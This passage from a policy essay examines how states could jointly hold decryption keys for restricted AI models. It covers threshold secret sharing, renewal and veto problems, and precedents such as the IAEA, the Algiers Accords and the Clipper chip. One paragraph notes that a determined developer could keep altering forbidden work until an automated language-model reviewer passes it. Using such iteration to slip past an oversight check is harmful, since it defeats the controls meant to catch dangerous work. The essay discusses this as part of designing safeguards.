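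The internet's root key shows how well this can work when the decision is simple. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that Verisign, which maintains the root records, submits its public keys a month or two before each signing ceremony. The ceremony produces signatures for the next calendar quarter, divided into nine slots of about ten days. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* adds that the organizers try to have at least four officers present, one more than they need, in case somebody cannot take part. A few people can therefore authorize three months of activity in one meeting, but they only have to confirm that they are signing the right keys, not judge how people will use the internet.

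Companies that look after digital money need more complicated rules. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) describes policies that require more approvers for larger transactions, and cumulative limits that the system can enforce without revealing the running total to any one party. A model custodian could borrow both ideas. A machine might approve small jobs, two officials might have to sign larger ones, and a monthly limit would make it harder to evade the rule by splitting a large job into small ones.

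The comparison has a serious weakness. The amount of a payment is a fair measure of what the owner could lose, but a request to a model has no such number. Although the custodian can measure how much computation a job uses, a short answer about a pathogen may be far more dangerous than a month of battery research. A rule based on computation would send the battery project to the officials and let the pathogen question through.

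A human reviewer could ask who wanted the answer and why, or notice that a request was strange in a way no rule had anticipated. Aarne and Petrie consider having a trusted third party supply that context, but note that this party would gain significant power over what people could do with their chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest using a language model as an automated reviewer, which would run on secure local hardware and examine records of the work without sending them elsewhere. This might restore some of the judgment lost without a human reviewer. But they warn that a determined developer could keep altering forbidden work until an automatic check passed it, and a language model reviewer would share this weakness.

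### When approvals lapse

Renewal each period looks like a sensible compromise, because people can make a real decision every few months and the hardware can enforce it in between. The most careful analysis of its dangers is Aarne and Petrie's study of the rules to be enforced by guarded chips. In the basic design, a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign each new set of rules. Each set expires after, for example, three months, and a chip locks if its owner hasn't installed a new set by then. Early sets might last only one month so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly.

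The expiry date is meant to keep every chip on the current rules, but it also gives each approver leverage over the others. An approver can refuse to sign an update and demand concessions as everyone's chips approach shutdown. Aarne and Petrie are most concerned about an approver that has secretly learned to defeat the locks on its own chips. It could refuse every update, wait for its rivals' chips to stop and keep running its own.

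The proposed remedy is to make an extension easier than a new grant. All the approvers would still have to sign new rules, but a majority, or even a single approver, could extend the old ones. No single state could then shut down the system by refusing to sign.

Easy extensions permit a different abuse. If all the approvers learn of a new danger and agree on stricter rules, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules and keep using them in some of its data centers. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules existed.

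Aarne and Petrie offer several partial defenses. Requiring more signatures makes it harder to grant an extension secretly but restores the power to withhold one. With three approvers, any two form a majority and can make demands of the third. Chips could report which rules they are using, but a state could claim that some chips were lost in transit. Each approver's signing key could be kept in a guarded processor that numbers its signatures and blocks conflicting ones, though the details need further research. Aarne and Petrie add that proving a signature was never given would probably require evidence from every device that contains the signing key.

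Expiry would also be less threatening if chips fell back to a basic set of permitted tasks instead of locking. That would be technically very difficult, and Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could fix a flaw in the fallback rules without the users' cooperation.

Aarne and Petrie do not apply this analysis to the keys of individual models, so the following example is an inference from it. Suppose A, B and C jointly control the key to A's model. All three must approve its first use, and each approval lasts three months. If an extension takes one signature, A can sign its own extensions indefinitely, so the arrangement amounts to a one-time activation. If it takes two, A needs either B or C to sign, and B and C can together stop the model by not signing. If it takes all three, either B or C can stop the model alone.

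Such a veto would probably become more valuable over time. If B and C refuse the first approval, A goes without a model it has never used. Two years later, A's hospitals and ministries may depend on the model, so B and C could demand more for the eighth renewal than for the first. They could let the approval lapse without accusing A of a breach.

Secret extensions should be easier to prevent for a model key than for chips. A single custody module could store the number of the current policy and reject anything older, whereas chip rules have to reach a very large number of chips. But parties that want continuity will want backup modules in several countries, and a backup that had lost contact with the others could still accept an extension of the old policy. Each additional backup therefore makes the rules easier to evade, even though it also protects the model from accidents.

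The parties could limit hold-ups by treating silence differently on A's machines and among the custodians. The model has to stop when A's machines receive no approval, because A could block an order to stop. Among the custodians, silence could count as consent, and the module would issue short-lived approvals until enough members voted to end them. A state that wanted concessions would then have to win an open vote instead of withholding its signature. But a deadlock would leave the model running, as it would with the Executive Council's off-switch. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar arrangement for chips, in which a license from any one of several major states is enough, so a chip stops only if all of them refuse.

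## Splitting a key among several holders

Joint control by A, B and C works only if none of them has the whole key. If each had a full copy, any one of them could decrypt the model alone. If only one had a copy, that state could lock out the others, and a fire in its vault could destroy the key. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, introduced the method that Forethought suggests for its six-of-nine rule. It splits a secret into n pieces so that any k of them recover it and fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

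Shamir began with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Nine holders with a threshold of six would need 126 locks and carry 56 keys each, whereas Shamir's method gives each holder a single number.

### A secret on a straight line

Two points determine a straight line, but one point does not. Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The dealer, who splits the secret, picks a random slope, here 3, and gets the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, and each holder receives its value at another point. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means dividing by 11 and keeping only the remainder:

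- Holder 1 receives f(1) = 8.
- Holder 2 receives f(2) = 11, which becomes 0.
- Holder 3 receives f(3) = 14, which becomes 3.

Holders 1 and 2 can subtract their shares to find the slope, 0 − 8 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from 8 gives the secret, 5. Holders 2 and 3 also find a slope of 3, and going back two steps from 0 gives −6, which is 5 modulo 11. Between holders 1 and 3, the shares change by −5, which is 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so the slope is 3 and the secret is 8 − 3 = 5.

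Holder 1 learns nothing about the secret from its share of 8 alone. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8; if it were 1, the slope would be 7. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely no matter how much computing power the holder has.

A real system replaces 11 with a prime number larger than any 256-bit key. For a higher threshold k, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that k points determine, so a six-of-nine scheme uses a polynomial of degree five.

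### Dishonest dealers, old thefts and the moment of use

Shamir's scheme protects the key against a single theft or accident, but the holders still have to trust the dealer to send correct shares. If the dealer gave holder 2 a 4 instead of a 0, the holders might not notice until they tried to use the key and failed.

Verifiable secret sharing removes this danger. drand's *Cryptography*, documentation for a network that produces public random numbers, explains a version by Feldman in which the dealer also publishes the numbers behind the line in disguised form. In the small example, the dealer could publish 2^5 and 2^3 modulo 23, which are 9 and 8. Holder 2 raises 2 to the power of its share, 2^0 = 1, and compares the result with 9 × 8^2 = 576, which is also 1 modulo 23. A false share of 4 would give 16, so holder 2 would detect it. Anyone can work back from 9 to 5 by trial when the numbers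 are this small, but this is impractical on existing computers with numbers as large as those in real systems.

The dealer still knows the secret and could keep a copy. Distributed key generation avoids this by having every holder deal shares of its own random secret and add up the shares it receives. Suppose the three holders choose the lines 2 + x, 9 + 4x and 5 + 9x. The sum is 16 + 14x, which modulo 11 is 5 + 3x, the same line as before. Holder 1 receives 3, 2 and 3, which add up to 8. The three now share the secret 5, which none of them has seen. A holder that receives a bad share complains publicly, and the sender must then publish the correct one or be excluded.

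According to drand's security documentation, the procedure requires that fewer than half of the participants be malicious and that everyone start with the correct list of participants' public keys. In drand, one trusted coordinator compiles this list. Treaty parties should probably exchange the keys directly, because a dishonest coordinator could enter several false holders and control their shares from the start. Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues (2026) present a protocol that separates generating a key from holding it, so governments could jointly create a key and give the shares to other bodies.

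A thief could also gather shares slowly, since a share stolen this year is still useful in five years. To prevent this, the holders can refresh their shares by jointly adding a random line that passes through zero. Adding 2x to the example gives 5 + 5x, which changes the shares to 10, 4 and 9 but keeps the same secret. A thief who combined holder 1's old share, 8, with holder 2's new one, 4, would calculate a secret of 1 instead of 5.

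Refreshing the shares matters a great deal for a key that has to last for years. Suppose there are nine holders, any six can use the key, and a thief has an independent 10% chance of stealing each holder's share each year. If the holders never refresh, the thief has a 61% chance of collecting six shares within ten years. If they refresh every year, the thief must steal six shares in the same year, and the chance over the decade falls to about 0.06%. The holders must destroy their old shares for this to work, because any six old shares of the same date still recover the key. Shamir observed that a departing holder's share is only really deleted when even that holder can no longer access it.

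The last danger arises when the holders use the key. Shamir imagined a company whose check-signing machine would read the cards of any three executives, build a temporary copy of the signature key and then destroy it. Anyone who had tampered with the machine could steal the key while that copy existed.

Threshold decryption lets holders decrypt a message without putting the key together. Holders 1 and 2 could recover the secret by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, since 2 × 8 − 0 = 16, or 5 modulo 11. In threshold decryption, each instead applies its own share to the encrypted message, and whoever combines the results performs the equivalent of that doubling and subtraction on them. In the sequence that *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes, the holders have one public key, with which anyone can encrypt. Each holder uses its share to produce a partial decryption,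 which does not reveal the message on its own, and combining enough of these recovers the message.

For state A's model, the message would be the wrapped data key. Each holder's module would independently check the attestation of A's machine and encrypt its partial decryption so that only that machine could read it. If the modules sent their partial decryptions unencrypted, the last holder to respond could combine the other five with its own to obtain and keep the data key. drand's documentation describes a similar attack, in which someone who disables enough of the other nodes becomes the "missing piece" and sees each result before anyone else.

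The custody key therefore never exists in one place, but A's machine must hold the whole data key to decrypt the weights.

### Sharing the key or dividing the model

It is easy to confuse sharing a key with two other arrangements, in which each holder stores part of the model itself. One is to apply Shamir's method to the weights. The other is to encrypt the weights and cut the file into chunks. The difference is large for a model of 2 terabytes with nine holders, where the key and weight shares have a threshold of six:

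| What each holder stores | Size per holder | Total storage | What five dishonest holders can learn | What would make the model unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A share of the 32-byte key | 32 bytes | 288 bytes, plus 2 TB for each copy of the encrypted file | Nothing, unless they break the encryption | Loss of four shares, or of every copy of the file |
| A Shamir share of the weights | 2 TB | 18 TB | Nothing, however much computing power they have | Loss of four shares |
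| One-ninth of the encrypted file | About 222 GB | 2 TB | Nothing without the key, but five-ninths of the model with it | Loss of one chunk, or of the key |

Sharing the key is easier because the encrypted file doesn't need to be secret. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which describes a file format for encrypted models, assumes that an attacker can copy and inspect the entire file. The weights should still be safe as long as the attacker lacks the keys, although the paper leaves the protection of the key service to others. The parties can therefore guard against accidents by keeping as many copies of the file as they want. It would still be sensible to keep the file away from the shareholders, because any six who had it could run the model without A.

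Secret-sharing the weights needs no encryption, so nobody can read the model by breaking a cipher. But six holders would have to send 12 terabytes whenever A needed to load it, which takes about two hours and 40 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. In principle, the holders could run the model jointly on their shares without ever rebuilding it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *TeeDAO* that each holder can do additions alone, but multiplications require several rounds of messages between them. Running a language model takes billions of multiplications for every word, so this method is unrealistic for a large one.

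Splitting the encrypted file into chunks offers much weaker protection than splitting the key. It does not create a six-of-nine rule for decryption, which still depends on who has the key. Losing one chunk would also leave part of the model missing. An error-correcting code can fix this by making any six chunks enough to rebuild the file, with each holder storing about 333 gigabytes, or 3 terabytes in total. This is a good way to store the file, and the parties could combine it with shares of the key.

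### Capture and blocking

When a key is split among n holders with a threshold of k, an attacker needs k holders to capture the key, meaning to be able to use it without permission. Blocking its use takes n − k + 1 holders, because that leaves only k − 1. If nine states adopt a threshold of six, an attacker needs six of them to capture the key and four to block its use.

Suppose each of the nine holders has a 10% chance of being compromised and a 10% chance of being unavailable when A needs the key, with all of these chances independent. The 10% figures are only meant to illustrate how much the choice of threshold matters.

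| Threshold (of nine) | Holders needed to capture | Holders needed to block | Chance of capture | Chance of blockage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006% | 0.83% |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | One in a billion | 61% |

The two risks are equal at a threshold of five because capture and blocking then take the same number of holders. Shamir recommended this balance, with n = 2k − 1, for protecting a key against both loss and theft. Raising the threshold from five to six makes capture about 14 times less likely and blocking about nine times more likely. Requiring all holders to take part nearly eliminates capture, but at least one holder would be missing on most days.

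The right threshold depends on how much harm it would do if the model could not run. If the treaty treats the model as a weapon that should almost never run, a 5% chance of finding it locked may be acceptable. If hospitals use it every day, the parties would probably prefer a threshold of five or six.

Some holders can be given more power than others. In Shamir's example, a company's president gets three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, so the president can sign alone but three ordinary executives must act together. States could divide shares in a similar way, according to financial or military importance, but they would then have to count shares rather than states to work out who could capture or block the key.

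### When all the holders have the same weakness

The capture figures depend heavily on the assumption that break-ins at different holders are independent. Suppose all nine holders use the same model of hardware module, and there is a 1% chance that it has a flaw an attacker can exploit. If it does, the attacker can take all nine shares with one technique. That 1% is about 156 times the 0.006% risk from separate break-ins at a threshold of six. Raising the threshold to nine would not reduce this risk, because the flaw exposes all nine shares. Separate break-ins would be the larger risk only if the chance of a common flaw were less than one in 15,000.

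Hardware is one possible common cause, but the holders might also install the same faulty software update, rent machines from the same cloud company or hire the same contractor. Political ties can have a similar effect. In Forethought's list of nine founders, the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance would need only one more state to reach six.

Xu and colleagues try to reduce this risk by giving the holders different kinds of protected hardware. They cite the messaging service Signal, which splits secrets for account recovery among several chip designs and cloud providers so that breaking one is not enough. Their prototype runs on two Intel technologies and one from the chipmaker Hygon, and automatically removes machines whose maker has announced a serious flaw. They assume that each type of hardware takes a different exploit to break, which may not be true of two designs from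 the same company.

The benefit can still be considerable. Suppose three suppliers each equip three of the nine holders, and each supplier has an independent 1% chance of a flaw that exposes all its customers. One flaw gives an attacker only three shares, so the attacker needs a second flaw or three more break-ins. If each holder also has the ordinary 10% risk of a break-in, the chance of capture is about 0.08%, compared with just over 1% when all nine share one supplier.

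The same division affects blocking. If one supplier has to take its modules offline for an urgent repair, exactly six holders remain, so the absence of any one of them stops the model. At a threshold of seven, the repair alone would stop it. Negotiators therefore need to know who makes the equipment when they choose a threshold.

A state might also plant a fault deliberately. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency introduced subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards. They think that a detailed international review, in which the designers justify every choice, would make hidden flaws much harder to introduce. A custody scheme depends on both software and physical defenses, and they expect the physical defenses to be harder to review because the science behind them is less established.

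### The drand network

The League of Entropy, a group of organizations in several countries, already runs a threshold system called drand. It produces random numbers that anyone can check and nobody can predict, for uses such as lotteries and audits. The League's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service* lists the internet company Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Chile among the founders, and also lists partners in China, Singapore and South Africa. The League says it has more than twenty members, although drand's *Join us as a partner!* gives the number as 15.

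The members hold shares of a signing key that they generated together. In each round, every node signs the same message with its share. Anyone can combine enough of these partial signatures into a full signature, and a hash of that signature is the random number. The newest version does this every three seconds. Romailler (2023), in *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*, notes that this version also supports timelock encryption, in which a sender encrypts a message so that the signature for a chosen future round will unlock it. This is close to threshold decryption, except that the network opens messages on a schedule, without anyone deciding whether to open them.

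When drand (2020) relaunched its main network, it had nine nodes and a threshold of five, as in the first row of the table above. But Protocol Labs, the company that led the work, seems to have run two of the nine nodes, so as few as four organizations could have reached the threshold.

The network has since changed its holders without changing its public key. In December 2020, drand tried to expand it from 18 nodes to 22, with a new threshold of 12. The first attempt failed because of a software bug (drand, *Mainnet resharing ceremony*, 2020), but the old holders kept producing random numbers, and drand completed the change a week later. On February 28, 2026, the drand status page showed 100% availability for the main network over the previous 90 days.

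Its test network, however, has had an outage. McClurg (2024), in *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February*, describes a group of 12 nodes with a threshold of seven, so losing six would stop it. Two nodes never completed key generation. A third stopped working with the others because its operator did not upgrade. At a fourth, a new employee accidentally overwrote the key. The network still appeared to work with the remaining eight nodes, one more than the minimum. Then a software update caused connection errors between them, and the network stopped for about 45 minutes.

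Ordinary neglect had used up most of the safety margin over nine months, and a shared software fault used up the rest. Nobody had attacked the network or refused to take part. A patch restored the network, but McClurg reports that the ceremony for issuing new shares then ran into further bugs, and the organizers called it off because it was late and some members could not stay. An international custodian would need to monitor how many holders could respond, replace missing ones promptly and avoid updating all of them at once.

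The network's independence also has limits, because its members run common software. The Swiss Threshold Association's *Advancing Threshold Cryptography* says that the association both oversees the League and maintains the drand code. Signing the next number in a sequence also requires no judgment, whereas a model's custodians would have to decide whether a government's request was justified. drand is good evidence that the cryptography works in daily use, but it offers little guidance on how nine states would behave when they disagreed.

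### Consent, and the weights after release

A holder who takes part under threat produces the same partial decryption as one who agrees. Other holders can verify that it came from the right share, but they cannot tell whether a minister approved it, an employee took a bribe or a soldier forced the holder to produce it. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses drand to choose samples for audits, and has to assume that fewer than the threshold number of nodes collude.

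Secret collusion might also leave no evidence. In drand, the combined signature is the same whichever members contributed to it. A decrypted data key likewise does not show which six holders recovered it. The parties could require every module to keep a signed log, but six colluding holders could try to bypass the logging, and the other three would have no reason to suspect anything.

The threshold also stops protecting the weights once the holders approve their release, because an attacker who can read the memory of A's machine then needs no shares. Scher and Thiergart warn that weight security strong enough to resist the most capable states could take many years to develop.

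## Inspectorate, neutral agent or group of states

Key shares work the same way whether the holders are governments, banks or international officials. The choice of holder starts to matter when a state asks to use its model and the holders must decide whether to allow it. The three main kinds of custodian differ in whose orders they follow, where they are based and how they make decisions.

An inspectorate is an international agency whose staff take orders only from the agency. It has its headquarters in one country, may keep equipment in several others, and answers to a board on which member states vote. A neutral agent is an outside state or institution, such as a central bank, that carries out instructions the parties have already agreed on. It is located outside the parties' territory and only has to decide whether a specified event has happened. In a group of states, each holder obeys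 its own government and keeps its key share in its own country, and a request succeeds when enough holders use their shares.

Suppose a new virus is spreading, and state A asks its custodian to unlock a restricted model for 60 days to design vaccines and antibodies. The agreement restricts the model because it could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Before unlocking it, a careful custodian would want to know whether the outbreak is as bad as A reports, whether the model would help, and whether A will use it only for medicine.

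### An inspectorate with a power it never used

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had a right to take custody of dangerous material since its founding. Nuclear reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, and once a reprocessing plant separates it from the used fuel, it can go into new reactor fuel or into a bomb. To prevent stockpiling, Article XII.A.5 of the IAEA's 1956 Statute lets the agency require a state to deposit with it any recovered plutonium or enriched uranium that the state does not need for research or for reactors that exist or are under construction.

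The IAEA's power to collect surplus nuclear material applies only to projects that it assists and to arrangements where the parties have asked for its safeguards, the system of inspection and accounting that checks for military use. The IAEA must also return the material "promptly" when the state asks for it back for a permitted use. Read literally, the article gives the agency no clear right to keep what it collects.

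The IAEA Statute's rules on storage are stricter. The agency must protect the material it holds against sabotage and "forcible seizure", and spread it out so that no country or region has a large concentration. Its staff, including guards, may not take instructions from any government. Negotiators could apply these rules to key modules almost unchanged.

A custody scheme for decryption keys modelled on the IAEA would copy rules that the agency has hardly had to apply. David Fischer, a former IAEA official, recalls in *Looking back* that President Eisenhower's main purpose in proposing the agency was to draw down Soviet and American stocks of bomb material until neither side had enough for a surprise knockout blow. By the time the agency opened in 1957, there was no prospect of this happening soon. A year later Japan asked the IAEA for three tons of uranium, which Canada donated. Fischer's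 *History of the IAEA* describes the agency as only the nominal supplier, because the uranium went directly from Canada to Japan. Berkhout (1997), in *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, found that the agency's rights to custody had "never been acted upon".

Governments came closest in talks on international plutonium storage from 1978 to 1982. In 1977, the IAEA's *International Plutonium Management* had pointed out that safeguards required a state to account for its plutonium but did not limit how much it could stockpile. The article suggested that it "may be timely" to consider activating the deposit power, through a system that would treat all countries alike and control the release of plutonium for domestic use as well as for export. In December 1978, the IAEA's Director General convened an expert group to work out the details.

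According to Berkhout, the group had trouble deciding which plutonium counted as "excess", where to store it and when to release it. Under the most comprehensive option, a state that wanted plutonium back would submit a "statement of use", which the IAEA would assess before releasing the plutonium. Under the voluntary option, a state would register its surplus and get it back immediately on request. The main dispute was over whether the IAEA could withhold plutonium if it doubted that the owner would use it peacefully.

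The group spent three years on a single design. Early in 1982, some developing countries proposed a looser scheme, and three other countries responded with one stricter than the original, as de Montmollin (1983) recounts in *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage*. The group forwarded all three without recommending any of them. In *International Plutonium Storage*, Turrentine (1983), writing from the US arms control agency, was still asking how to make the idea attractive to the countries that had the plutonium. The location of storage was also sensitive. In a written answer (UK Parliament, *plutonium storage*), a British minister said his government did not envisage storing any plutonium except what came from reprocessing in Britain.

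An expert group that reviewed this and similar efforts for the IAEA (2005) concluded that they had failed mainly because states could not agree on the commitments and conditions for taking part. Countries that planned to reuse plutonium worried that suppliers might cut them off. The nuclear industry also grew more slowly than expected, which made the problem seem less urgent. *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a background paper by IAEA staff, adds nationalism, mistrust and Cold War rivalry to the causes. The main plutonium countries had refused custody, but Fischer notes that they later agreed to publish how much plutonium they had in storage.

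The IAEA has since acquired some enriched uranium with donors' money, so no state had to give up material of its own. The 2005 group suggested that the agency might run a fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel for states whose normal supply fails, and the agency has had one in Kazakhstan since 2019. The agency's Board set the conditions for release in advance.

A's request for its model would revive the argument over release. If the treaty copied Article XII.A.5, A would declare a medical purpose and the inspectorate would have to return the key promptly. It could check A's machines and monitor the work, but it could not refuse. If the treaty followed the strict plutonium option, the inspectorate would assess A's statement of use first. This might resemble the Statute's procedure for new nuclear projects, in which the applicant explains the project's purpose and extent, the IAEA may send experts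 to examine it, and the Board considers its usefulness, feasibility and safety. Approval takes a simple majority of the governors voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of the Board. An inspectorate with virologists and AI engineers on its staff could do this well, though probably not in a day. The treaty might therefore let the inspectorate's director approve a few days of emergency use while the board assembled.

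Plutonium is also easier to ration than a model. A state can keep what its reactors need and deposit the rest, and inspectors can weigh whatever they return. A model can't be divided this way, because the same weights that help design a vaccine could help design a virus, and releasing the key releases all of them. The right to withhold therefore matters more for a key than it did for plutonium, and states would probably resist it at least as strongly.

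*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonize national rules, monitor compliance and eventually try out data center audits and inspections. If such an agency also held the decryption keys, it could stop a government's model as well as report on it, a power close to the one that states declined to give an international body over plutonium.

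### A neutral agent with one fact to check

In November 1979, Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage, and the United States froze Iran's assets. By January 1981 the two governments were ready to exchange the hostages for the assets, but neither wanted to go first. Algeria, which had been carrying messages between them, offered a way to release both almost at once.

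Under the Algiers Accords, which Algeria announced on January 19, 1981, the United States moved about $8 billion in Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once the 52 remaining hostages had left Iran safely, Algeria's government would certify this to its central bank, which would order the Bank of England to transfer the money. Until then, either side could cancel on 72 hours' notice, and the money would go back to the United States unless the hostages left in the meantime. The hostages flew out on Algerian aircraft on January 20, and the central bank gave the order. Iran received a little under $3 billion. The rest was used to repay bank loans to Iran or held in reserve for disputed ones.

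The arrangement worked because Algeria had to establish only one easily observed fact, whether all 52 hostages had left Iran. Algeria did not need to judge anyone's motives, and because the hostages were on its own planes, it did not have to take either government's word. Both governments could see the departure, so neither could plausibly dispute the certificate. Iran also could not reverse the departure after it had the money.

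Other parts of the same accords had no such simple test. Claims against Iran by American citizens and companies depended on contracts, damages and law, so the accords sent those claims to a tribunal in The Hague, with a separate $1 billion account to pay the awards. The exchange of hostages for assets took about a day, but the tribunal was still hearing disputes between the two governments four decades later.

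For A's health emergency, the treaty would need an equally clear trigger. An obvious candidate is the World Health Organization (WHO) declaring a "public health emergency of international concern". A central bank could read the announcement and have its module release the key within an hour. But the decision would still require judgment, now by the WHO. In January 2020 the WHO's advisers disagreed about the new coronavirus, and the declaration came a week after their first meeting. A state that wanted its model back would also have a new reason to lobby the WHO.

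The trigger can also be met when A does not need the model. The WHO declared an emergency over polio in 2014 and kept it in force for more than ten years, and a key tied to any such declaration would have been available that whole time. The treaty could also require that the model be necessary for the response, but a central bank has no way to check that.

The accords could also have failed fairly safely, since the money would have returned to the United States. But returning a key to the state that deposited it would unlock the model, so a neutral agent in doubt would have to do nothing, and A might not accept that in the middle of an outbreak.

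### Many holders, but buildings in one country

The internet's root key is a working example of shared control by people from many countries, since using it requires three of seven officers. ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, chooses the officers from the worldwide technical community. They are private individuals and do not represent governments. ICANN streams the signing ceremonies online and publishes the scripts and recordings, so outsiders can follow each step.

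Both ceremony facilities are in the United States, in Virginia and California. Each officer keeps a metal key to a deposit box, not a piece of the signing key. The box holds a smart card that helps activate the signing module, and the card stays in the building. The officers' nationalities therefore offer limited protection against the host state, which could find the module and the cards in one place. Rival governments sharing a model key would want their shares on their own territory.

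In April 2020, when the pandemic prevented officers from traveling to the root key ceremony, several of them sent their metal keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, to reduce the need for another meeting. This was sensible for a signing key, but the same arrangement for a decryption key would have given one team in one country everything it needed to unlock the model.

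A signature, unlike a decryption key, is useful only when someone shows it to others. To send a bank's customers to a false website, a thief with ICANN's root key would have to deliver forged records to their computers. Anyone who saved those records would have evidence of misuse, because the signature would pass the check against the public key but would not match any signature from the published ceremonies. A thief who attacked a single victim on a network the thief controlled might escape notice, but widespread misuse would be hard to hide, and ICANN could respond by replacing the key.

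Colluding holders can decrypt a model in secret without sending anything to anyone else. Outsiders might learn of it only through a whistleblower or an unexplained data center, perhaps years later. Video of every official ceremony would show that those decryptions were proper, but it could not rule out others. A long record without known misuse, which is good evidence that a signing key has not been misused, is therefore much weaker evidence for a decryption key.

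Suppose nine governments hold shares of A's key, and any six can approve a request from A. A sends all nine the same evidence, and each consults its own health ministry and intelligence service. The modules need only seconds to respond, so the wait depends on how long the sixth government takes to agree. Some of the nine may be competing with A to develop a vaccine, and others may want a promise of doses before they approve.

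Lowering the voting threshold after a deadline could help a group of states avoid deadlock. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes such a rule in the satellite organization's first agreements, from 1964. Important decisions needed the American votes plus 12.5% from other members. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. This prevented the European members from blocking those decisions indefinitely, but the United States still needed some allied support.

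Sixty days would be far too long in A's case, since an outbreak that doubles every week grows about 380-fold in that time. A limit of 60 hours would be more useful. But the number of shares needed to use a split key does not fall automatically when a deadline passes. The treaty's secretariat could hold a tenth share, usable only after the deadline, so that five governments would then be enough. The governments would have to trust the secretariat not to use its share early, or trust the hardware holding the share to prevent that.

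### Speed, expertise, exposure and replacement

The estimates of speed below are rough and assume that the treaty already has rules for emergencies.

| | Inspectorate | Neutral agent | Group of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks if the board must vote, hours if the director can act alone | Hours after the trigger, but no release without it | Hours to weeks, depending on the last government needed |
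| Expertise | Its own scientists can question A's plan | Enough to confirm the trigger | Uneven, with each government making its own assessment |
| Exposure to one state | Moderate, and lower if it spreads its modules across several countries | High, since one state can reach the whole key | Low if the shares are really kept in different countries |
| Ease of replacement | Difficult, because members must reform or replace a treaty body | Fairly easy if the parties agree on a successor | Possible one holder at a time, but hard if the departing state objects |

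Replacing an inspectorate could take years. Amending the IAEA's Statute, for instance, requires a two-thirds vote of its General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. The parties can replace a neutral agent by moving its module or re-encrypting the data key for a new agent, if the old agent never had a readable copy. A group can issue new shares without the departing member, as drand's operators have done, but the remaining holders must destroy their old shares.

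A treaty could also divide the work between an inspectorate and a group of states. Algeria's government certified the departure of the hostages, its central bank gave the order, and the Bank of England held the money. For a restricted model, an inspectorate could examine A's medical plan and its machines, and a group of states could hold the key shares. The governments would then start from one technical report instead of making nine separate inquiries, which should save time. Under a six-of-nine rule, any four of them could still block the request, but they would be blocking one that the inspectorate had found sound.

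## The Clipper chip and other failed key escrow schemes

In the 1990s, the US government tried to set up key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of an encryption key and may release it under stated conditions. Two official custodians would hold the copies and release them only under written rules, so that police could listen to encrypted telephone calls. Limiting what a state does with an AI model is a different purpose, but the program is the best-documented attempt at key escrow.

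In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that AT&T, then his employer, announced in 1992 a device that would encrypt calls on any ordinary phone. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a substitute, the Clipper chip, and AT&T agreed to use it in return for a large government order. On April 16, 1993, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the plan as a voluntary program to make telephone calls more secure while meeting the needs of law enforcement.

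### From a court order to a decrypted call

NIST, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department, made the design a federal standard in February 1994. Under the *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), or FIPS 185, the chip encrypts each call with an 80-bit session key. Each chip also has its own permanent key, the unit key, which consists of two components of at least 80 bits each. Two escrow agents each hold one component. The first agents were NIST and an office of the Treasury Department.

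With every call, the chip sends a Law Enforcement Access Field, which contains the chip's serial number and the session key encrypted under the unit key. The chip encrypts the whole field under a "family key" shared by all the chips. FIPS 185 does not give the field's length, but Denning and Smid's 1994 article, *Key Escrowing Today*, puts it at 128 bits. The article is an insiders' account, since Dorothy Denning had reviewed the system for the government and Miles Smid managed it at NIST.

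When police with a court order to tap a line find that the calls are encrypted, they pass one through a special computer, which uses the family key to read the serial number. They send this number to both escrow agents with a certificate stating the wiretap's legal authority and duration, and a government attorney confirms that the wiretap is lawful. Officers from each agency then bring the police its component of the unit key on a floppy disk. The computer combines the components, recovers the session key and decrypts the call. Both speakers use the same session key, so the police need the unit key of only one telephone. They must erase the key when the authorization ends. Denning and Smid wrote before the agents had released any key components for a real wiretap, and expected a later, automated version of the process to take no more than two hours.

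A custodian of model weights would use the same layers of encryption, with the model's data key in place of the session key. The split is simpler than Shamir's. The computer rebuilds the unit key by comparing the two components bit by bit and writing a 1 wherever they differ. If one component starts with 0110 and the other with 1101, the unit key starts with 1011. Neither agent can learn anything about the key from its own component, and either can block a release.

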